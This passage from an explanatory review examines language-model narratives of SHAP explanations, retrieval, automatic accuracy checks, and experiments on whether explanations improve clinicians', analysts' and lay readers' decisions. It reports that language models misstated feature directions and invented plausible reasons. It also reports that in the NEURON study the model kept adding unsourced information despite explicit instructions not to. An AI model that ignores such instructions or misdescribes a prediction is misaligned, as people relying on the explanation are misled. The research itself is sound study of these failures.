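### Retrieved documents

Retrieval is meant to replace the language model's memory with sources that someone can check. Miyaji and Corrêa (2025), in *Enhancing ML Explainability with Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested it with an income-prediction model on the records of 100 people from the Adult census dataset. One language model planned the search, two others searched the web and a document collection, and two more condensed the findings and wrote the explanation. The collection held articles and books on machine learning and explanation methods, and earlier studies of the same dataset.

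A language model scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

| Version | Soundness | Fluency | Completeness | Context-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 4.96 | 4.98 | 4.99 | 4.64 |
| Document collection | 4.94 | 4.99 | 4.98 | 4.86 |
| Documents and web search | 4.97 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 4.96 |

Retrieval raised context-awareness by a statistically significant 7% and hardly affected the other scores. But the version without retrieval already scored 4.64, so the language model had largely met the judge's criteria without any documents.

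The judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, which had also written the explanations. A machine learning expert independently rated some of them. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.825, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was a more moderate 0.583.

The scoring guide is a bigger problem. An explanation gets full marks for context-awareness if it includes "further explanations of what may cause a specific contribution", even if it doesn't show that the cause is the right one. Miyaji and Corrêa describe their explanations as "causally grounded", but their experiment didn't test any causal claims.

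Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) used more carefully chosen sources in *NEURON*, a system that explains the predicted risk of death for intensive-care patients with acute heart failure. *NEURON* gives the language model the SHAP values, the patient's measurements and clinical notes, a standard vocabulary of medical concepts, and a list of published danger thresholds for the 18 clinical features.

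Over 30 runs on the same patient data, a different language model scored the narrative and a plain-text version of the SHAP values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Criterion | SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

The narrative scored much higher on average, but almost none of the gain was in faithfulness. No clinician took part in the scoring. By a stricter count, the narrative gave the correct name, value and direction for only 72% of the items it had to cover. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report that the language model kept adding information that was in none of its sources, despite explicit instructions not to.

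*NEURON* also improved the predictions, raising the AUC from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77 across four types of model. The gain came from new input features based on each patient's medical codes, not from the narratives.

Patient notes are the most promising source of missing facts about an individual patient, and *NEURON*'s prompt puts them in a separate section. But the narrative ends with a paragraph that combines everything, and under the prompt's rules, it cannot mention SHAP or attributions. In the published example, this paragraph lists high blood urea, low urine output, low oxygen "likely due to pulmonary edema" and acute respiratory failure. A doctor reading it cannot tell which findings affected the prediction and which came from the notes or general medical knowledge.

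Readers may value retrieved context even when it contains little information. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explained a model of stock returns and added past periods when the importance of its features had changed in a similar way. Ten people interested in investing each compared narratives with and without these periods for two cases. The average rating was 3.62 out of 5 with the periods and 3.16 without them, and the largest increase was in willingness to use the narratives.

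Kim and colleagues also checked how closely market returns after the retrieved periods matched the return that actually followed. The average error was 0.03996, compared with 0.04040 for periods chosen at random. They present the periods as background, not forecasts, but an investor who reads what the market did after those periods will probably find it hard not to treat it as a forecast.

### Reasons in the world and reasons in the model

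Retrieval's main fault is that a document can explain why a feature matters in the world, but not why the model used it. For example, suppose a hospital connects a language model and a medical library to the pneumonia model that learned to treat asthma as protective. SHAP attributes −6 percentage points to asthma, while the library contains articles on how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma.

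The language model might follow the articles and write that asthma raised the predicted risk, which fits medical knowledge but misdescribes the prediction. Or it might keep the minus sign and explain it, perhaps by saying that inhalers protect the lungs. This would be worse than showing the chart alone, because the explanation could reassure a doctor who would otherwise have been alarmed by the minus sign. A useful response would report the conflict: "Asthma lowered the predicted risk, although medical sources describe it as a danger. Check this before relying on the prediction."

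Language models tend towards the first response. In one of He and Martens's cases, a model predicted whether a student would pass an exam, and a lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing. The narrative presented the lack of support as a disadvantage. If the SHAP value reflected a quirk of the data, the corrected narrative hid a flaw that a teacher might have wanted to know about.

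The real reason for the asthma pattern was routine intensive care, which would not have appeared in a medical library but might have appeared in the hospitals' own admission rules. None of these systems searched for documents about how the records were created, which are more useful for explaining such a pattern than documents about the subject.

### Reversed signs and invented reasons

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, checked a narrative about a borrower whom a model had rated as high risk. The narrative attributed the rating to the borrower's age, income, home ownership and plan to use the loan for a business venture. In the combined SHAP and LIME values given to the language model, age, income and the venture had all lowered the risk, so three of the narrative's four checkable statements gave the wrong direction. The statement about home ownership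 was right, because renting had raised the risk. The narrative left out the loan amount, which had also raised the risk. The text was still fluent and gave the correct risk level.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured how common such errors are for 400 people with unfavourable predictions, 100 from each of four datasets. The predictions led either to a refused loan or to a hypothetical outcome: a refused promotion, compulsory remedial classes or rejection from law school. Five language models each wrote a narrative for every person, covering the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table gives the percentage of correct statements.

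| Language model | Feature values | Directions | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

These figures are per feature, and each narrative covers three features. If errors were independent, about 4% of Claude's narratives and 64% of GPT-4o mini's would give at least one wrong direction. The two most expensive models made the fewest errors, so newer models may well do better. But organisations that must keep personal data in-house often use small models, which did worst here. Leaving a feature out completely was rarer than getting its direction wrong, and even the small models mentioned at least 91% of the top three features on every dataset.

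In 86% of the cases where the language model got a feature's direction wrong, it presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". In the German Credit data, for example, having no checking account and having a credit history labelled "critical" counted in an applicant's favour, though both sound bad. GPT-4o mini never described either correctly.

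Sometimes the decision was unfavourable even though all three top features were favourable, because smaller effects or the model's starting point outweighed them. This happened to a third of the students. Two of the language models then generated a false explanation, that the records of students who had never failed a class showed past "challenges". GPT-4o mini also changed the facts in some narratives about promotions. It described employees who had received job offers from other companies as having few such offers, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence.

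An applicant who gets a narrative like this may try to change something that was already helping them. The narrative also makes the decision harder to contest, because the applicant would be arguing against reasons that played no part in it.

### Differences between social groups

Errors that depend on feature values can affect some groups more than others, even if the language model treats everyone alike. In the promotion data, having one to five years of experience was always favourable. GPT-4o mini described it as unfavourable in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability. This level of experience was more common among women (53%) than men (26%), so the narratives gave the right direction for the most important feature to 37% of women and 70% of men.

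To find the source of such gaps, Van den Bulck and colleagues generated each narrative in three ways. They gave the language model the person's protected attributes (such as sex, age or race), withheld them, or swapped one and left everything else the same. The predictive models never used these attributes. If swapping an attribute changes the narrative, the language model is reacting to that attribute. If the gap remains when the attribute is withheld, the other features are causing it.

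The gap in accuracy came from the features. When the researchers labelled younger employees as older, for example, the accuracy of the narratives about them stayed about the same. Hiding the protected attributes therefore didn't help, and it made GPT-4o mini invent a lack of outside job offers more often, in 20 of 38 cases compared with 6 when it knew the attributes.

Other gaps came from the race label itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, a disclaimer that attributes such as race had played no role in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%. The disclaimer was true, but it used up part of the 250-word limit on narratives. Non-white applicants' narratives covered 14.7% of the features outside the top three when Claude was given their race, and 28.0% when it was not.

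Some labels led to false or unkind narratives. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of narratives for students in poorer health and 2% for the others, and nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the result. GPT-4.1 used less positive language for boys than for girls. When the researchers relabelled girls as boys, the language in the girls' narratives became only as positive as in the boys'.

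The study found no significant differences between groups only when it used one of the two most accurate language models and withheld the protected attributes. With 100 people per dataset, it could have missed smaller gaps. Not every gap is unfair, however. For example, women's law school narratives mentioned college grades more often because more women had good grades, which gave a fuller account of their case.

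### Checking the narrative against the numbers

In most checks, a language model first reads the narrative and extracts each feature's rank, direction of effect and value. Ordinary code then compares these with the SHAP table. For the narrative about the loan applicant, the comparison looks like this.

| Feature | Rank in table and text | Direction in table and text | Value in table and text |
|---|---|---|---|
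| Missed payments | 1, 1 | raises, raises | 2, 2 |
| Debts | 2, 2 | raises, raises | 45%, 45% |
| Age of account | 3, 3 | **lowers, raises** | 9 years, 9 years |

The ranks and values are all correct, but only two of the three directions are. He and Martens calculate the accuracy for each of the three quantities over *K* narratives with *n* features each as

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_{ij}$$

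where *c* is 1 if the extracted item matches the table and 0 if it does not. An item that the narrative leaves out also counts as 1, so "several missed payments" is as good as "two". Van den Bulck and colleagues exclude missing items instead. If a narrative gives one value correctly, gets one wrong and omits the third, its accuracy is 2/3 by the first rule and 1/2 by the second. Scores from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

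He and Martens used this check to correct narratives automatically. They took 100 narratives about students, football teams, borrowers and patients, choosing the least accurate of four batches to leave room for improvement. About 30 contained at least one error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a list of the features with errors and the type of each error, and rewrote the narratives up to twice.

| | Before | After one revision | After two revisions |
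|---|---|---|---|
| Rank accuracy | 0.905 | 0.970 | 0.990 |
| Direction accuracy | 0.958 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Value accuracy | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| Narratives with errors | 30 | 6 | 3 |

Weaker language models needed more detailed feedback. With the same brief feedback, Llama 3.3 still had 23 faulty narratives after two revisions, but only 13 when the feedback also gave the right answer. Most models improved little with more revisions. Accuracy was lower when the narratives covered eight features instead of four.

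Having another language model also comment on how well the text flowed undid much of the progress. At the end, 28 narratives had errors, and rank accuracy had fallen to 0.860. That model had suggested grouping similar features, which broke the order of importance, and had sometimes suggested reversing an effect to fit common sense.

The checker makes mistakes too. One narrative listed four features in the right order but introduced the last with "most critically". The checker reasonably took this to mean a higher rank. The system then gave an instruction to put the sentences in the order they were already in, and the narrative never changed. Taking a majority vote of five language models as checkers reduced the errors for most models, but all five could misread a vague sentence.

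The same checker guided the revisions and measured the result, so part of the gain may come from wording that is easier for the checker to read. He and Martens found examples of this, such as a revision that labelled a feature "the second most impactful factor". Such wording probably makes the ranking clearer to people too.

Preventing errors is better than correcting them, and Kim and colleagues showed that ordinary code can help prevent them. Their narratives described how the importance of features had changed over six months. When Qwen3-32B worked out the changes from the monthly figures, the evidence supported 69.6% of its claims. The share rose to 90.3% when code calculated the trends in advance, and to 99.6% when code also listed which features had overtaken others. These figures are for a list of claims that the model produced along with the text, not for the text itself. The narratives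 were accurate but dull, and a language model rated them about 2 out of 5 for how well they combined the evidence.

*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes a stricter audit. The baseline, the contributions mentioned and a remainder must add up to the prediction, and every number in the text must come from the explanation. For the loan applicant, in log-odds, this means

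−2.20 + 1.50 + 0.80 − 0.60 + 0.10 = −0.40

The remaining 0.10 comes from the seven features the narrative leaves out. The audit also compares any recommended action with the one the original model's output implies.

Even this audit would pass the sentence "People often miss payments after losing a job", because it contains no number, rank or direction to check. An applicant who has never lost a job might reasonably object to it. The checks cover only the part of the narrative that restates the SHAP values, not the knowledge the language model was used to add.

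The added knowledge can be checked against trusted sources, but this doesn't show whether the narrative describes the model accurately. *NEURON* includes a score for clinical plausibility, which compares the narrative with published thresholds and the directions of effect that doctors expect. If a model has learned to treat asthma as protective, a narrative that says the model treats it as harmful would score higher on such a test than one that reports the model correctly.

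It is therefore safer to keep the explanation of the prediction separate from the outside knowledge. Code can write the explanation from a template: "Two missed payments raised your predicted risk the most. Your debts also raised it, and the age of your account lowered it." The language model can add general information under a separate heading, with a source for each statement and a note that the prediction does not take this information into account. The result reads less like a story, but the reader can see which statements are about the model.

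## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

An accurate, clearly written explanation may not improve anyone's decisions. Only an experiment can show whether it does, and the result depends on what the researchers measure.

### Liking, understanding, following and deciding

A person can like an explanation, understand it, follow the advice that comes with it, or decide correctly without doing the others. In interviews by Haas and colleagues, most of the group liked the SHAP chart best, but a clinician admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value was. A loan officer can understand that a model gives great weight to debt and still follow the model when it is wrong.

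Ratings are the easiest of these outcomes to collect. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians at one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven questions, and average scores ranged from 3.60 to 4.60. The paper warns against treating these ratings as evidence of clinical benefit. Ratings also depend on format. Rago and colleagues found that people tend to prefer text to charts.

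Tests of understanding often ask people to predict a model's output from an explanation, but few jobs require this because the software displays the output. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which success at such predictions did not predict whether explanations helped people with a real task.

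Even a study of real decisions may not show whether the explanations helped. In an early test of SHAP, five anaesthetists judged which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. As Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, no group saw the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions alone may have produced the whole improvement.

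### Whether clinicians follow the advice

The usual measure of following is the weight of advice. If *J*₁ is a person's first judgement, *A* the advice and *J*₂ the final judgement, it is

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{J_2-J_1}{A-J_1}$$

Suppose a surgeon plans to order 4 units of blood for an operation, the software recommends 2, and the surgeon settles on 2.5. The weight of advice is (2.5 − 4)/(2 − 4) = 0.75, so the surgeon has moved three quarters of the way toward the software's recommendation.

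*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions before and after seeing the software's advice in one of three forms: the result only, the result with SHAP, or the result with SHAP and a clinical explanation. Each form came with six vignettes (short case descriptions), and the experiment counterbalanced the order of the forms so that it would not favour any of them.

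| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Trust score | 26 | 29 | 31 |
| Satisfaction score | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The weight of advice for the whole group was about 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Senior faculty doctors were the most sceptical at first and changed the most. The differences were not statistically significant among fellows or among clinicians in surgical departments. Weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.58 in surgical departments and from 0.43 to 0.83 in emergency departments.

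This is good evidence that explanations can make clinicians more willing to accept advice, and that a clinical explanation adds to the effect of a SHAP chart. It doesn't show that their decisions improved, because none of these measures accounts for the right answer. The surgeon's weight of advice is 0.75 whether the surgeon corrected most of an error (if the patient needs 2 units) or introduced one (if the patient needs 4).

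Greater acceptance would therefore mean greater accuracy only if the advice was better than the clinicians' own first judgements. The reported results do not show that the advice was always correct, or why the clinical explanation worked. Its medical content may have persuaded the clinicians, or they may have responded to any well-written paragraph. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a group that sees a well-written paragraph about a different patient.

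### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

A series of experiments on payment fraud has used accuracy as its main outcome. In the earliest, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three fraud analysts reviewed real transactions from an online retailer. They worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's risk score as well, and finally with an explanation too. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree ensembles.

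The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they had only the data. Adding the model's score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding explanations recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The explanations seem to help compared with the score alone, but the whole system seems to make analysts less accurate than they would be with no model.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and made it more like their job. In the original, half the transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those the analysts normally review. In the repeat, the analysts could also escalate a case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Each condition included 500 transactions, up from between 200 and 300.

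Accuracy treats every mistake as equally serious, so Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with a measure of lost revenue, percent dollar regret:

$$\text{regret}=\frac{\displaystyle\sum_{\text{blocked genuine sales}}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v+\sum_{\text{missed frauds}}\alpha\,v}{\displaystyle\sum_{\text{all genuine sales}}(1+\lambda)\,v}$$

Here *v* is the transaction's value, β is the probability that a blocked customer gives up the purchase, and δ is the probability of losing that customer's future business, which is worth λ times the purchase. A missed fraud costs α times its value.

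Suppose β = 0.5, δ = 0.1, λ = 3 and α = 3, and the genuine sales under review total 1,000 dollars. Blocking a genuine sale of 200 dollars costs (0.5 + 0.3) × 200 = 160 dollars, and missing a fraud of 20 dollars costs 60 dollars. The regret is 220/4,000, or 5.5%. An explanation that helped analysts avoid the first mistake would save 100 dollars more than one that helped them avoid the second, but both would raise accuracy equally.

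Amarasinghe and colleagues also added one group with random explanations and another with irrelevant ones. These groups serve the same purpose as a placebo group in a drug trial. If analysts do as well with random explanations as with real ones, the content of the real ones isn't what helps them. With these changes, the researchers found no evidence that adding SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter explanations improved decisions compared with showing the model's score alone.

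The setting may have made it hard for any explanation to help. The retailer's software automatically approved low-risk transactions and rejected high-risk ones, so analysts mostly saw those with scores between 500 and 617 out of 1,000. Scores in this range are inconclusive, and explaining how the model reached one may give an experienced analyst little to act on. But these are also the transactions for which the company needs human judgement.

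The human-centred audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues extended this work to four public datasets. None of the eight versions of Shapley values reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision with an explanation were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without one.

Participants were more confident with three versions of SHAP, although their decisions were no better. The odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times as high with conditional SHAP, 1.55 times with a version that uses counterfactual cases as baselines, and 1.49 times with a version that uses averages as the baseline. Interventional SHAP, at 1.11, had no clear effect. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Higher confidence is a warning sign of this bias, but it does not by itself prove that people followed more wrong advice.

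The model's errors affected participants' decisions far more than the explanations did. The further the model's score was from the truth, the less often participants decided correctly, and no explanation made up for this. Developers often use automatic measures to choose between explanations, such as how quickly the model becomes uncertain when the top-ranked features are removed. In the audit, however, none of these measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and explanations concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence.

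### Narratives with language models as readers

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a placebo to test narratives written from SHAP values. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the narratives and also acted as the readers, making 2,730 judgements in five experiments with no human participants.

The model being explained predicted a French household's electricity use for the coming week from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. Readers always saw the features and the prediction. In the comparisons below, they also saw the SHAP values, and some saw a narrative as well. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

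| Task | No narrative | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the prediction's error is | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| Same task, in the experiment with a placebo | 45.0 | 47.9 |
| Predict how the output moves when three features change | 53.3 | 57.9 |
| Judge the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| Recognise that a prediction from normal inputs is reliable | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| Recognise that a prediction from altered inputs is unreliable | 30.0 | 15.0 |

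None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that narratives don't help. In the first row, the data are compatible with a narrative halving the odds of a correct answer or raising them by almost half.

SHAP values were also unlikely to help readers judge the size of an error, because they do not show how accurate a prediction is. The error was between 5 and 15% in 29 of the 60 test weeks, so a reader who always chose that range would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than the readers in any group.

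In the placebo group, each reader saw a narrative about a different week. These readers were right 45.8% of the time, about as often as the others. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.90 with a mismatched one and 3.95 with the correct one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence regardless of its content. The figures fit that conclusion but do not prove it, because the increases are small, the one for mismatched narratives narrowly missed statistical significance, and failing to detect a difference between the two kinds of narrative does not show that they have the same effect.

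The strongest result came from altered inputs. The researchers changed the household's past consumption to values that made no sense for the season, too low in winter and too high in summer, and ran the model and SHAP again. Readers called 30% of the resulting predictions unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one. The narratives described the SHAP values accurately, and this made strange inputs sound normal. They also made readers slightly more likely to accept predictions from normal inputs, so they encouraged acceptance in general.

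Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be even more susceptible to fluent text than language models are, but only an experiment with people could confirm this. Their suggested remedy is worth trying even without that confirmation. Software can compare each input with the training data and show a warning about unusual values before the narrative, so that the fluent text cannot obscure it.

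### Estimating the age of a fetus from a scan

Two recent medical experiments with human participants measured accuracy. Both involved images and neither used SHAP, so they are relevant to how people respond to explanations in general.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Each participant judged 65 images unaided, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The explanation showed which parts of the image resembled parts of images from the model's training data.

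Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and then to 14.3 with the explanation. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The explanations always came last, so practice may also account for some of the second improvement. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better by copying its estimates.

The averages combine opposite effects, since explanations reduced the error of six participants, by up to 7.1 days, and increased that of the other four, by up to 4.6 days. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to be those who had improved (a correlation of 0.74). This gives some support for asking people whether explanations help them, but it comes from only ten participants, and Nicolson and colleagues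 cite an earlier study of prescribing in which doctors' ratings of explanations were unrelated to how much influence the explanations had.

The weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71, but the increase was not significant. To find out whether participants had relied on the model at the right times, Nicolson and colleagues compared the model's error with the error in each participant's first estimate.

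| | Person moved towards the model | Person did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model was closer to the truth | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Model was further from the truth | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose a sonographer first estimates 150 days, the model says 135, and the sonographer changes the estimate to 141. The weight of advice is 0.6. The change was appropriate if the true age is 140 days, because the model was closer, but it was over-reliance if the true age is 148 days, because the first estimate was closer. Participants relied appropriately in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, again no significant difference. With explanations, they ignored a better estimate from the model (under-reliance) more than twice as often as they followed a worse one (over-reliance).

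Participants' confidence rose slightly after they saw the explanations, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5, but their trust in the model did not. By the end of the study, they were also less comfortable with using such software at work. An explanation can reduce trust by showing clinicians that the model relies on factors no clinician would use, which is a benefit only if the model is wrong to rely on them.

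### Diagnosing skin conditions

The largest of these experiments with people is reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *Nature Medicine* published the paper in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In one part, 623 members of the public each judged whether the skin lesion in each of 12 photographs was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Participants saw its prediction and confidence either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or a text written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

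The AI raised the public's average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each form of advice.

| Form of advice | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The text helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. For instance, when the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, the text described the mole as asymmetrical. That description was plausible from the photograph, and a layperson had no way to know that asymmetry alone does not prove a mole is a melanoma.

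The text's overall benefit, shown in the last column, depends on how often the AI was right, so that column alone isn't enough reason to recommend the text. If the effects in the other two columns stayed the same, the benefit would disappear at an AI accuracy of 61%, because 0.61 × 13.4 and 0.39 × 21.1 are both about 8.2. Below that, people would do better without the AI. They might learn to trust a poor system less, but they would have little chance to learn this from only a few predictions.

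In another part of the study, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely diagnosis for photographs of many skin diseases. Only 11.5% of their first choices were correct without the AI, and its help raised this by 21.5 points. Wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy. Text explanations gave the smallest improvement, 17.7 points. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, but the 8.1-point advantage over text explanations was not statistically significant.

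Xu and colleagues attribute the physicians' resistance to their expertise, which let them check the text against what they knew. Results from 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more on the same task, support this. However, physicians who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose, and switching from one wrong diagnosis to another does not lower it. The physicians would also have more than doubled their accuracy by simply copying the AI, which was right in about 79% of their cases.

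Even without an explanation, wrong AI advice can mislead doctors in a task they normally do well, and experience only partly protects them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

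Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's prediction. In half the setups, participants made a decision before seeing it, and in the rest they saw it first. Final accuracy was about the same, but seeing the prediction first made participants more likely to be "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who received text explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the prediction first.

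Deferential members of the public were also less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8% compared with 72.5%). This suggests that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead, though some of the difference comes from how deference was defined. Each person saw only two photographs on which the AI was wrong, and someone with little skill is likely to get both wrong with or without the AI.

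Some results are more favourable to explanations. In the same study, physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had the text (0.49) than when they worked without the AI (0.08). Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues report that accuracy itself improved in their eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*.

The form of an explanation can also matter. *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation formats in radiology. According to the summary *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. The language model was explaining its own diagnosis,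 which is a different task from describing another model's SHAP values. These findings show that explanations can help, but they give no reason to assume that a particular SHAP chart will.

### Designing a test

An organisation that wants to know whether its explanations help has to test them on its own task, with its own data and the people who will use them. Suppose a lender wants to find out whether a SHAP explanation improves its loan officers' decisions. It could use past applications with known outcomes and assign each one at random to one of four conditions:

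1. the application alone
2. the application and the model's score
3. the application, the score and its SHAP explanation
4. the application, the score and a SHAP explanation that belongs to another applicant

The difference between conditions 1 and 2 is the effect of the score, and the difference between 2 and 3 is the effect of adding the explanation. If officers do equally well in conditions 3 and 4, the content of the explanation is probably not helping them. The borrowed explanation should come from an applicant with a similar score, or officers will see that its total doesn't match the score shown. Mismatched explanations should be tested only on closed cases, because they could harm an applicant whose case is still open.

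The choice of applications matters as much as the choice of groups. A random sample would be mostly routine cases that the model gets right, so the lender should deliberately include enough of three other kinds of case.

The test should include cases the model gets wrong, to show whether the explanation helps officers notice an error or leads them to accept it. These cases should include both risky applicants the model would approve and safe ones it would refuse. They should not all come at the start, because early errors would make officers more wary.

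**Unfamiliar inputs.** These applications are unlike anything in the training data, such as one from a person in a new kind of job. The right response is to distrust the score and look further, so officers need the option to escalate a case at a realistic cost.

In cases with **decisive outside context**, the officer also receives a fact that the model did not have, such as a signed contract for a better job. A person can add the most in these cases, but none of the experiments above that measured accuracy had a separate set of them. Some of the added facts should be irrelevant, or already reflected in the model's score through a proxy, so that officers cannot do well by overriding the model whenever they receive an extra fact.

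The lender then has to report each kind of case separately. The invented results below show why.

| Kind of case | Share of real cases | Correct with score only | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, model right | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Model wrong | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| Unfamiliar input | 5% | 30% | 15% |
| Decisive outside context | 5% | 60% | 50% |
| Weighted average | 100% | 80.5% | 81.5% |

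The explanation raises the average by a point but makes decisions worse in every situation where the lender most needs a human. If mistakes cost more in those cases than in routine ones, the explanation does harm overall, so the lender should also weight each mistake by its cost, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did.

A test of explanations should mainly measure whether decisions were right. For a loan, that means whether the applicant repaid, which the lender knows only for people it approved. The lender may need independent experts to judge some of the refused applications, and should report those results separately. Time is a useful second measure, since an explanation that saves ten minutes without reducing accuracy is useful. Loan officers' confidence is informative only when the lender compares their confidence in right decisions with their confidence in wrong ones. If officers will record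 a first judgement before seeing the model's score in their normal work, they should do the same in the test, because the order affects how much they defer to the model.

Small tests will miss effects that matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%, the lender needs about 1,100 decisions in each group, and more if the same few officers make them all, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. With 500 in each group, it could reliably detect only rises of about 7 points or more. To draw conclusions about a particular kind of case, it needs a similar number of decisions on cases of that kind, so it may be able to detect only large effects in the rarer ones.

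The lender can use the results to decide when to show explanations, rather than keeping or dropping them altogether. If explanations help with routine cases but make officers less likely to question unfamiliar inputs, the software can show a warning instead of an explanation whenever an application falls outside the training data. The lender would then have to test that version too.
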